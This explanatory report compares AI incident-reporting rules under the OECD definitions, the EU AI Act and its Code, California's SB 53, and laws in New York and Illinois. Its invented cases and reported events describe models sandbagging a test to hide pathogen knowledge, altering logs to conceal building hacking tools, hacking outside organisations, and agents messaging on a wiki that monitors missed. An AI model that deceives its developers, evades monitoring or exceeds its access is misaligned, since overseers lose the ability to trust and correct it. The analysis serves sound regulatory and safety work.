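| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | Any of these: (1) someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury"; (2) a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; (3) loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; (4) a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
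| Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it |

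The OECD and EU definitions of a serious incident are similar because the OECD aligned its wording with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. They still differ in some ways. For example, the OECD definition includes harm to communities, which does not appear in the Act.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have

The OECD distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Near misses count as hazards. A government that adopted both terms could require reports on either.

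The AI Act covers only harm that has happened. The EU Code adds the term "near miss", but signatories do not have to report each one separately. Under the rules Samwald and colleagues wrote, a company considers near misses when it identifies a model's risks. If it later reports a serious incident, it must include any related patterns detected by its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. A near miss can also require the company to update the Model Report it gives the AI Office.

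In California, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, deception by a model, is reportable if it poses a danger, even if no harm has occurred.

### How serious the harm must be

A single death qualifies as a serious incident under both the OECD's definition and the AI Act. Under California's law, any bodily injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, but harm from a catastrophic risk has to reach the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in damage, excluding any fall in a company's share price. If a model carried out an unsupervised cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it.

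The AI Act sets no figures, and many of its terms are vague or undefined, which DLA Piper (2025) reported had drawn broad criticism from industry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* likewise noted that the law does not make it entirely clear how severe an incident must be. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems fills in some of the detail:

- Health: serious harm includes a life-threatening injury, a longer stay in hospital, and a psychological illness that prevents someone from functioning normally from day to day.
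- Infrastructure: a disruption is irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical facilities, or if essential records are lost for good.
- Rights: only breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale are reportable, such as a recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity.
- Property: the damage should leave the property unfit for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. The Commission lists other factors too, including cultural value and people's livelihoods.

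A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify, which excludes many disruptions. If an AI agent shut down a regional power grid for ten days and engineers then fully restored it, the blackout would not qualify on this ground. It would still be a serious incident if a patient died or had to stay longer in hospital because of it.

The Commission reads the rights category more narrowly than the Act defines it. Article 3(49) requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", but sets no such threshold for breaches of fundamental-rights law. Read literally, it could make a chatbot's disclosure of one person's address a serious incident. The Commission argues that because the reporting duty covers only serious incidents, the rights category must also be limited to serious breaches.

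### What counts as a cause

Both the OECD and the EU include harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". Under the draft guidance, an incident causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. If a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because a system misread a scan, the system has indirectly harmed the patient.

The Commission would limit indirect causes to cases where people used the system as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The OECD has no such limit and includes deliberate misuse. It also includes harm from the ordinary "use" of a system, even if nothing went wrong with the system. The AI Act requires an "incident or malfunctioning". It does not define "incident", but the Commission's examples include misclassifications and unexpected behaviour.

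Suppose a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, the attack closes a hospital's emergency department, and a patient dies on the way to another hospital. This is a serious incident under the OECD's definition. It probably is under the AI Act too, if the misuse was foreseeable and the criminal could not easily have carried out the attack without the model. It would not normally be reportable in California, because the criminal directed the attack, the developer had not lost control of the model, and only one person died.

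### Models, systems and work before release

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, but Article 55 of the Act places the frontier developers' reporting duty on providers of models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this mismatch by applying the same four kinds of harm to an incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model.

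A product built on another company's model can have a serious incident that the model's developer may not have to report. Suppose a company builds a hospital triage tool on a frontier model but connects it to the wrong patient records, and a patient dies. The model's developer may have nothing to report, because the model worked correctly with the information it received. California addresses such cases in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

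Rules on testing and internal use differ more. The OECD counts harm during development, such as copyright infringement in training. SB 53 covers a frontier model's development, storage and use as well as its release, so an accident inside the company can count. The only test behavior it exempts is deception that the test was designed to elicit.

The EU's position on incidents before release is less certain. Signatories to the EU Code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. But the Act exempts some models that have not reached the market, so a company whose unreleased model caused harm in a test could argue that it had no legal duty to report, especially if it never meant to sell that model.

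### The mismatch over cyberattacks

The EU Code gives signatories a few days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach" that their model has led to. Such breaches include cyberattacks and exfiltration, in which an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the model's weights or moves them out of secure storage. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, so a breach counts under the Act only if it leads to one of the four listed harms.

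Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident." A signatory could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms in that definition. The deadline would still have a purpose on this reading, because the Code allows more time to report other serious damage to property.

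The European Commission takes the broader view. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as reportable, in addition to the four harms. It reasons that such breaches may affect the provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the model secure. The Code partly supports this view, since its signatories agreed to interpret it in line with guidance from the AI Office.

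However, the guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company could argue there that the Commission had added a fifth kind of harm to a list of four. This argument would be reasonable, because a breach can be relevant to a company's security duties without being a serious incident. But relying on it would be risky, since the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The argument would be easier to make for a company such as Meta, which never signed the Code.

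The broader view also leaves open what makes a breach "serious" and which breaches are "related to the model". The theft of weights is clearly related to the model. A model breaking into another company's servers is a less clear case, although the Code's wording includes attacks to which the model contributed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

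### Three invented cases

| Case | OECD | AI Act, wording alone | EU Code, with the Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no harm yet | Hazard, and possibly an incident | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A user's suicide after long chatbot conversations | Serious incident, if the conversations contributed | Reportable if the model's behaviour was a cause | Reportable if the developer has good reason to suspect a link | Probably not reportable |
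| A model that hides a dangerous ability | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable as an incident, but relevant to the Model Report | Probably reportable |

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights from the developer's servers and nobody has used the copy yet, the theft is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because someone could plausibly use the model to cause harm. It might also be an incident, since the OECD counts financial losses and violations of intellectual property rights as harm. But that harm has to come from an AI system's development, use or malfunction, and breaking into a server may not count as any of these.

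If someone steals a copy of an AI model, the only harm covered by the AI Act's wording that is likely to result is harm to the developer's property. The theft would probably fail the draft guidance's test for serious damage because the developer's own copy still works. The developer has to report the theft only under the Commission's broader view, which includes exfiltration.

California's SB 53 lists the theft of model weights first among reportable incidents, but developers must report it only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer can therefore wait until someone is hurt, and by then the thief may have passed on many copies. The law's whistleblower section has a broader definition that includes thefts causing "damage to, or loss of, property", but this only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not change what their employer must report.

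Suppose a man with depression talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several hours a day over four months. The chatbot increasingly agrees that his life is hopeless, and he kills himself. His death is a serious incident under the OECD's definition if the conversations contributed to it, even if the chatbot worked as its developer intended.

A death also meets the AI Act's standard of severity, so any dispute would be about the cause. Under the EU Code, a signatory must report a death if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. Transcripts in which the chatbot encouraged the man would probably meet that standard, even if the developer argued that the model had not malfunctioned and that his illness caused his death. The developer would have a much stronger case for not reporting if the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to contact a doctor or a crisis line.

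Under California's SB 53, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer would have to report it only if the chatbot's behaviour amounted to a "loss of control", which the law does not define. A model that ignored its safety training might fit the phrase, but legislators seem to have meant something more drastic, such as a model that escapes human supervision.

Suppose a model hides what it knows about dangerous pathogens by deliberately giving wrong answers in a routine biology test. Engineers find out a week later, when they read its reasoning. The model has harmed nobody, so this is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but not a serious incident under the AI Act.

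The EU Code's definition of deception explicitly covers this kind of sandbagging. But signatories must assess deception as a risk and do not have to report it as an incident. The developer would have to correct its risk assessment, and the AI Office would see the result in the Model Report, possibly months later if the model was not yet on the market.

California's law fits this case best because the model deceived its developer during a test designed to measure biological knowledge, not to elicit deception. The developer would still have to decide whether poor answers in a test "subvert" its monitoring, and whether the hidden ability materially increases catastrophic risk, as knowledge of pathogens might. If the engineers had designed the test to see whether the model would hide its knowledge, the law's exception for such tests would apply, even if they had discovered the same dangerous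 ability.

Definitions of a reportable incident differ mainly because lawmakers were worried about different risks. The AI Act uses one definition for both recruitment software and frontier models, and it works best when an identifiable person has suffered harm. California's legislators were concerned with catastrophes, so their definition includes an early warning sign that the EU's omits, but excludes most harm to individuals.

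### One system and one event

Both laws work best when one AI system causes one event. The AI Act refers to "an AI system", and California's catastrophic threshold applies to "a single incident" involving "a frontier model". Harm from AI may instead build up over many small events, or arise when several systems interact.

Suppose criminals steal a frontier model, and over a year it carries out 40 separate unsupervised cyberattacks, each causing $100 million of damage. The damage totals $4 billion, but no single attack reaches California's $1 billion threshold. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report, unless regulators treated the campaign as one incident.

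Interactions between systems cause a different problem. Suppose trading agents from three companies react to one another's sales and cause a crash that bankrupts a pension fund, and that any two of the agents would have been enough to cause it. Each company could claim that its own agent did not meet the Commission's test for a cause, because the crash would have happened without it. Each could also point out that its agent had followed its instructions.

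The OECD anticipated both problems with definitions that cover a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". Perset and Aranda specify that this includes interactions between agents. The EU Code lists collusion and conflict between models among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories should therefore consider such interactions when they assess a model, although their duty to report depends on what their own model led to.

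### The case for a high or a low threshold

One reason for a high threshold is that, as the Commission warns in the draft guidance, authorities could receive information that requires no action if reporting doesn't focus on serious incidents. If the AI Office received 10,000 reports a year, of which ten mattered, and spent two hours on each report, the work would take 20,000 hours. That is full-time work for about 12 people, or nearly a third of the office's 38-person AI safety team.

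Reports also take companies a lot of work. For each serious incident, a signatory to the EU Code has to reconstruct the chain of events, identify the victims and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. If it had to do this for every minor failure, it might have less time to investigate the dangerous ones.

A third concern is that a candid report could help someone suing the company. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may reassure companies in their dealings with the AI Office, but a claimant can still rely on the underlying facts if they become public.

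The main argument for a low threshold is that minor failures may give warning of rare disasters. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, though they give no data on how often this happens. Whether an event meets a harm-based threshold also depends partly on luck. If the maintainer in the British test had accepted the malicious code, the agent would have behaved the same way, but the event might have become a serious incident.

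Early reports also help preserve evidence. The Code warns that relevant information is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they learn of a serious incident. This is a strong reason to make companies keep records of minor failures, but it does not show that they should send every record to a regulator.

The argument about noise is weaker for specific events that are dangerous even before anyone gets hurt. Thefts of frontier model weights should be rare, and officials would want to know about every one. Deception is harder to define, and companies might report trivial examples, but California has limited this problem by requiring reports of deception only when it involves a material increase in catastrophic risk.

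## How a serious incident is reported in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted by act legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Commitment 9 of the EU Code sets specific deadlines for signatories, while the article only rules out "undue delay". Signatories promise to look for incidents, collect nine kinds of information, send a first report within 2 to 15 days, update it every four weeks and send a final report. They also promise to match the resources they put into this work to the severity of the incident and their model's part in it. Small and medium-sized companies may be exempt from some of the reporting commitments.

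Experts disagree about whether the legal duty covers accidents before release. *Recital 115*, part of the act's explanatory text and reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes a duty that arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. His argument is a serious one because a court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

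### Finding out about an incident

Much of the harm a model causes may occur in products that other companies built on it, where the developer cannot easily see it. Under Measure 9.1, signatories therefore add to their own monitoring by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

Developers also help others report incidents, including users and companies that modify the model or build products on it, by telling them about direct channels to the developer or the authorities, "if available". Measure 9.1 does not require a developer to create such a channel.

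According to the European Commission, the AI Office has a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel where companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider. Both are for suspected breaches of the act rather than incidents, but an employee who knew that a company had concealed an incident could use the whistleblower tool to tell the Office.

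### What a report contains

Under Measure 9.2, a developer records and reports at least:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material is available on the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
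9. any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first report covers items 1 to 7. The developer adds items 8 and 9 later because they can take weeks of technical work. It only has to report what it knows and note any gaps, so an unfinished investigation doesn't excuse missing the first deadline. Reports on more severe incidents need more detail.

Item 7 lets a developer ask officials to do something it cannot do itself, such as warn every company that runs similar equipment. On item 6, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about planned measures, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

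### The deadlines

The type of harm determines how soon the first report is due.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

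A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack. The deadlines seem to reflect urgency more than severity, since an attack may still be spreading and officials may be able to limit it. They are probably counted in calendar days, because the Code uses "business days" elsewhere.

If the incident remains unresolved, the developer sends an updated report at least every four weeks after the initial report. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. If similar incidents occur during these periods, the developer can add them to the reports on the first incident but must still meet that incident's deadlines.

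Signatories keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They keep documents describing a model's design and testing for at least ten years after its release.

### A worked example

In this invented case, an electricity company uses an agent, built on a developer's model, to help run a regional grid. On 27 February the agent sends a series of wrong switching commands that destroy two large transformers and black out three towns. The company has to replace the transformers, so the disruption probably counts as irreversible. The company first blames faulty equipment, but on 1 March it finds the agent's commands in its logs and calls the developer.

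| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The transformers fail, but the developer does not know that its model was involved |
| 1 March | The developer learns of its model's involvement, which starts the two-day period |
| 3 March | First report due |
| 31 March | Updated report due, four weeks after the first |
| 20 April | The company finishes replacing the transformers, and the incident is resolved |
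| 19 June | Final report due, 60 days after resolution |

In its first report, the developer identifies the model, the three towns and the sequence of commands. It says it has blocked the agent from operating switches and recommends that officials warn other grid operators. It adds that it does not yet know why the model sent the commands.

By 31 March the developer's engineers have reproduced the fault. In the updated report, the developer explains that the model misread a sensor and treated a live line as disconnected. In the final report, it adds three near misses from January that help explain the blackout. Each time, the model had proposed the same mistake and a human operator had rejected it.

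The update's due date depends on when the developer files the first report. If it had filed on 2 March, a day early, the update would have been due on 30 March. If the repairs had continued into May, a second update would have been due on 28 April.

The date of resolution is harder to determine, because Measure 9.3 does not define "resolved". Suppose the company had restored power on 4 March by rerouting it around the broken transformers. A developer that treated this as the resolution would not have to send an update, and its final report would be due on 3 May. A developer that waited for a complete redesign of the agent could delay the final report for a year, but it would still have to send updates every four weeks and include whatever it had learned about the cause.

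### What starts the clock

The period for the first report begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, not when the harm occurs, so a report can be on time even if it arrives long after the incident. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into an insurance company on 1 April. The insurer discovers the breach on 20 May and tells the model's developer on 1 June. A report on 6 June would be on time, 66 days after the attack.

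Because a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, a developer cannot wait for proof. But the wording leaves room for dispute about when the developer became aware of its model's involvement. Suppose that in the grid case the developer had known on 27 February that its model was running in the control room, but had reasonably believed that a human operator had sent the commands. It could argue that it became aware only when it saw the logs. An official could reply that the developer already had enough reason to suspect the model and should have checked sooner.

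Measure 9.3 also does not specify whose awareness of an incident starts the clock. A customer might describe an incident to a junior support worker on Monday, and the company's lawyers might hear of it two weeks later. If the clock starts on Monday, the company has missed three of the four deadlines before its lawyers learn of the incident. The measure also allows a developer to miss a deadline in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

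A developer that monitors its models less closely will usually learn of incidents later, and so can report them later. Measure 9.1 limits this advantage by requiring companies to look for incidents, so a company that deliberately ignored warnings would breach it. A company whose monitoring is merely poor is harder to deal with. In 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on a dormant German wiki for two months. The Next Web pointed out that none of the monitoring in place had caught this, and that a reporting system that depends on the provider noticing first has an obvious weakness.

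### The form, confidentiality and blame

The European Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission issued the template as a PDF and a Word file and said it would make reports more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

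act legal expected the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, and found none. This is a small omission, but an official with several documents on one incident would have to work out from their contents which was the latest. A separate draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), does distinguish final reports. It also lets a provider close a case as "non-reportable" if it explains why. A similar option for general-purpose models might encourage developers to report early, while they are still unsure whether an event qualifies.

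The AI Office must treat the reports as confidential under Article 78 of the act, which protects trade secrets among other things. Developers may also redact a report where another EU law requires it, for instance to protect personal data. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to describe a security flaw candidly, since attackers will not read the report. It also prevents the public from checking whether companies meet their deadlines. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki but would not reveal when.

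act legal compare the rule that a report admits no wrongdoing to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubt whether it is certain to hold in practice. The rule offers limited protection in any case. In the grid case, the AI Office could not treat the report itself as a confession, but it could use the facts in it to open an inquiry into whether the developer had tested the model properly.

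### Developers that have not signed

Developers outside the Code, such as Meta, must also report without undue delay, but the Code's deadlines do not bind them. As with their other duties, they must show the Commission that their own procedure is adequate. If a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) covers the duty, they could follow that instead under *Article 55*.

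A developer that has not signed the Code might allow itself ten days to report a theft of model weights, twice as long as the Code does. This would not automatically break the law, but the developer would have to explain why it needs ten days when its competitors have agreed to five. It could also argue that a theft that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident under the act, as the previous section explained.

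The Code has no fines of its own, so the difference between signatories and other companies is smaller than it looks. A signatory that reports a theft after seven days has broken its promise to report within five. The AI Office can fine it only if it has also broken the act, for example because seven days was an undue delay. But the signatory would find it hard to argue that seven days was reasonable after agreeing to five.

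### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office generally starts by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice", and promises to intensify them. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to use formal powers where these talks are not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) lists them by article:

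- Article 91: demand information and documents, such as training data summaries
- Article 92: have independent experts evaluate a model, with technical access to it
- Article 93: require a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- Article 101: impose fines.

After the blackout, the Office could demand the developer's records of the agent's commands and have experts test the model with the same misleading sensor readings. If the model repeated the mistake, the Office could require the developer to block its use for switching until the developer had fixed the fault. A recall would be harder to justify if the problem affected only one use.

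The maximum fine depends on a company's size because the higher of the act's two limits applies (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer with a worldwide turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. The Office can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. A developer that reports on time but withholds its logs may therefore fare worse than one that reports a few days late and cooperates.

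Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to an AFP report quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

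### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the act sets up another reporting procedure, for providers of high-risk systems such as recruitment software. They report to the market surveillance authorities of the country where the incident happened, which check whether products on sale follow EU rules.

| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Article 55 and, for signatories, Commitment 9 | Article 73 |
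| Main recipient | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| In application | Since 2 August 2025 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The deadlines in the Code match those in Article 73, apart from the one for cybersecurity. Article 73 also has a two-day limit for "widespread infringements", breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several countries. The act itself sets the Article 73 limits for high-risk systems, so a provider can't avoid them by declining to sign a code.

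Commentators differ on when the 15-day reporting period begins. BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* counts from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) add that the provider must have established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Under both procedures, the first report can be incomplete.

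Article 73 goes further than the Code in protecting evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Commitment 9 has no such rule, so the developer in the grid case could retrain its model on 1 March and report two days later, although it would still have to keep its records of what went wrong.

A company that sells a high-risk product built on its own frontier model may eventually have to report one incident under both procedures. For now, only the procedure for models is in use. The European Commission planned to finish its guidance on Article 73 in time for August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but it does not appear to have published a final version since the draft of September 2025. The guidance is no longer urgent because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has postponed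 the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission announced that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that the EU already regulates.

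## Reporting in the United States

No U.S. federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The binding duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

### How a developer reports in California

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES accepts reports through a secure online portal, described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Members of the public can also use the portal, but Cal OES only has to review developers' reports.

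The form asks for four things, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short, plain statement of what happened
4. whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write code. On 4 May its engineers discover that the model has been altering its own activity logs to hide that it was building hacking tools. The developer concludes that this deception materially increases catastrophic risk, so it must report by 19 May. The report could be a single paragraph. The developer would not have to explain the cause, describe its response or hand over the logs. A signatory to the EU Code would have to cover all three in some form when reporting a serious incident. If the developer learned more in June, it could amend the report, but the law would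 not require it to. SB 53 also gives the office no power to demand records or test the model, whereas the EU's AI Office can do both.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within that time. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened, so the 24-hour deadline will mostly matter when someone has been hurt and others are still in danger.

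The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request.

### Internal use and public reports

Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" the developer chooses. The final law keeps the assessments confidential, but an earlier version of the bill would have made them public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September.

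The summaries matter because several of the 2026 breakouts involved models in testing. Under the EU Code, a developer's full Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market. A California official could read a summary of an unreleased model's risks months earlier, but only if the developer had assessed them.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. The report must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

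From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with all reports anonymised and combined. CalMatters notes that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous. The first summary may also omit the year's best-known events because, in Fischer and Presta's judgment, no breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

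### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with directors every quarter.

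Legislators removed contractors from these protections when they amended the bill. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something wrong must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident and making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so a company with revenue of $400 million could miss the deadline without risking this fine. Even for the smallest company the clause covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the AI Act.

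Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they receive. His group had studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents.

### Testing under the company's own framework

SB 53 contains no test that a model must pass. A large frontier developer writes and publishes a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. They include:

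- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies as a result
- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased weights
- its response to critical safety incidents
- the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The law adds to the Seoul promises an obligation to follow the framework once it is published. The attorney general can sue a company that commits to running 200 hacking exercises before every release and then runs 50, but would struggle to show a violation if the company had committed only to appropriate cyber testing. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by being specific, which discourages the transparency the law is meant to promote.

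Developers can also change what they wrote, as they can under the Seoul promises. They have 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the explanation may come after the model's release.

The duty to follow the framework may still cover some events that the reporting rules miss. Suppose a company's framework promises that test agents will have no internet access, but an agent breaks into another firm's systems through a connection that an employee left open. If nobody is injured, the company probably does not have to report the break-in, but it has broken its framework and could face a penalty.

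### Standards and equivalent rules

A framework under California's SB 53 must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name or require any particular standard or practice. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align their frameworks with NIST AI 600-1, the US agency's guidance on generative AI, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Doing so might help a company defend its framework, but SB 53 does not treat a certificate as proof of compliance.

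California lets a developer comply by following another set of rules only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are federal. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead. Voluntary guidance could qualify, but a developer that had declared it would follow the guidance would violate California law by breaking it.

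The EU Code cannot qualify, however strict it is. A developer that reports an incident to the AI Office within two days must still report it to California if it meets the state's definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have treated a developer as meeting its publication requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules. It would also have shielded compliant developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 includes neither provision.

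### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with its sponsors, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought the act much closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

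Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, restores both. All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of a critical safety incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
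| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
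| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, and the company's lawyers confirm it on 10 March. In Illinois the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the report is due at 9 a.m. on 4 March. In California the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. The report is due on 16 March if strong evidence is enough, and on 25 March if discovery requires confirmation.

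New York's wording is the least clear. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting either from "a determination" that it has occurred or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. Regulators will presumably apply the earlier deadline, which makes the report due on 4 March. But a developer could argue that it may choose either deadline and file on 13 March.

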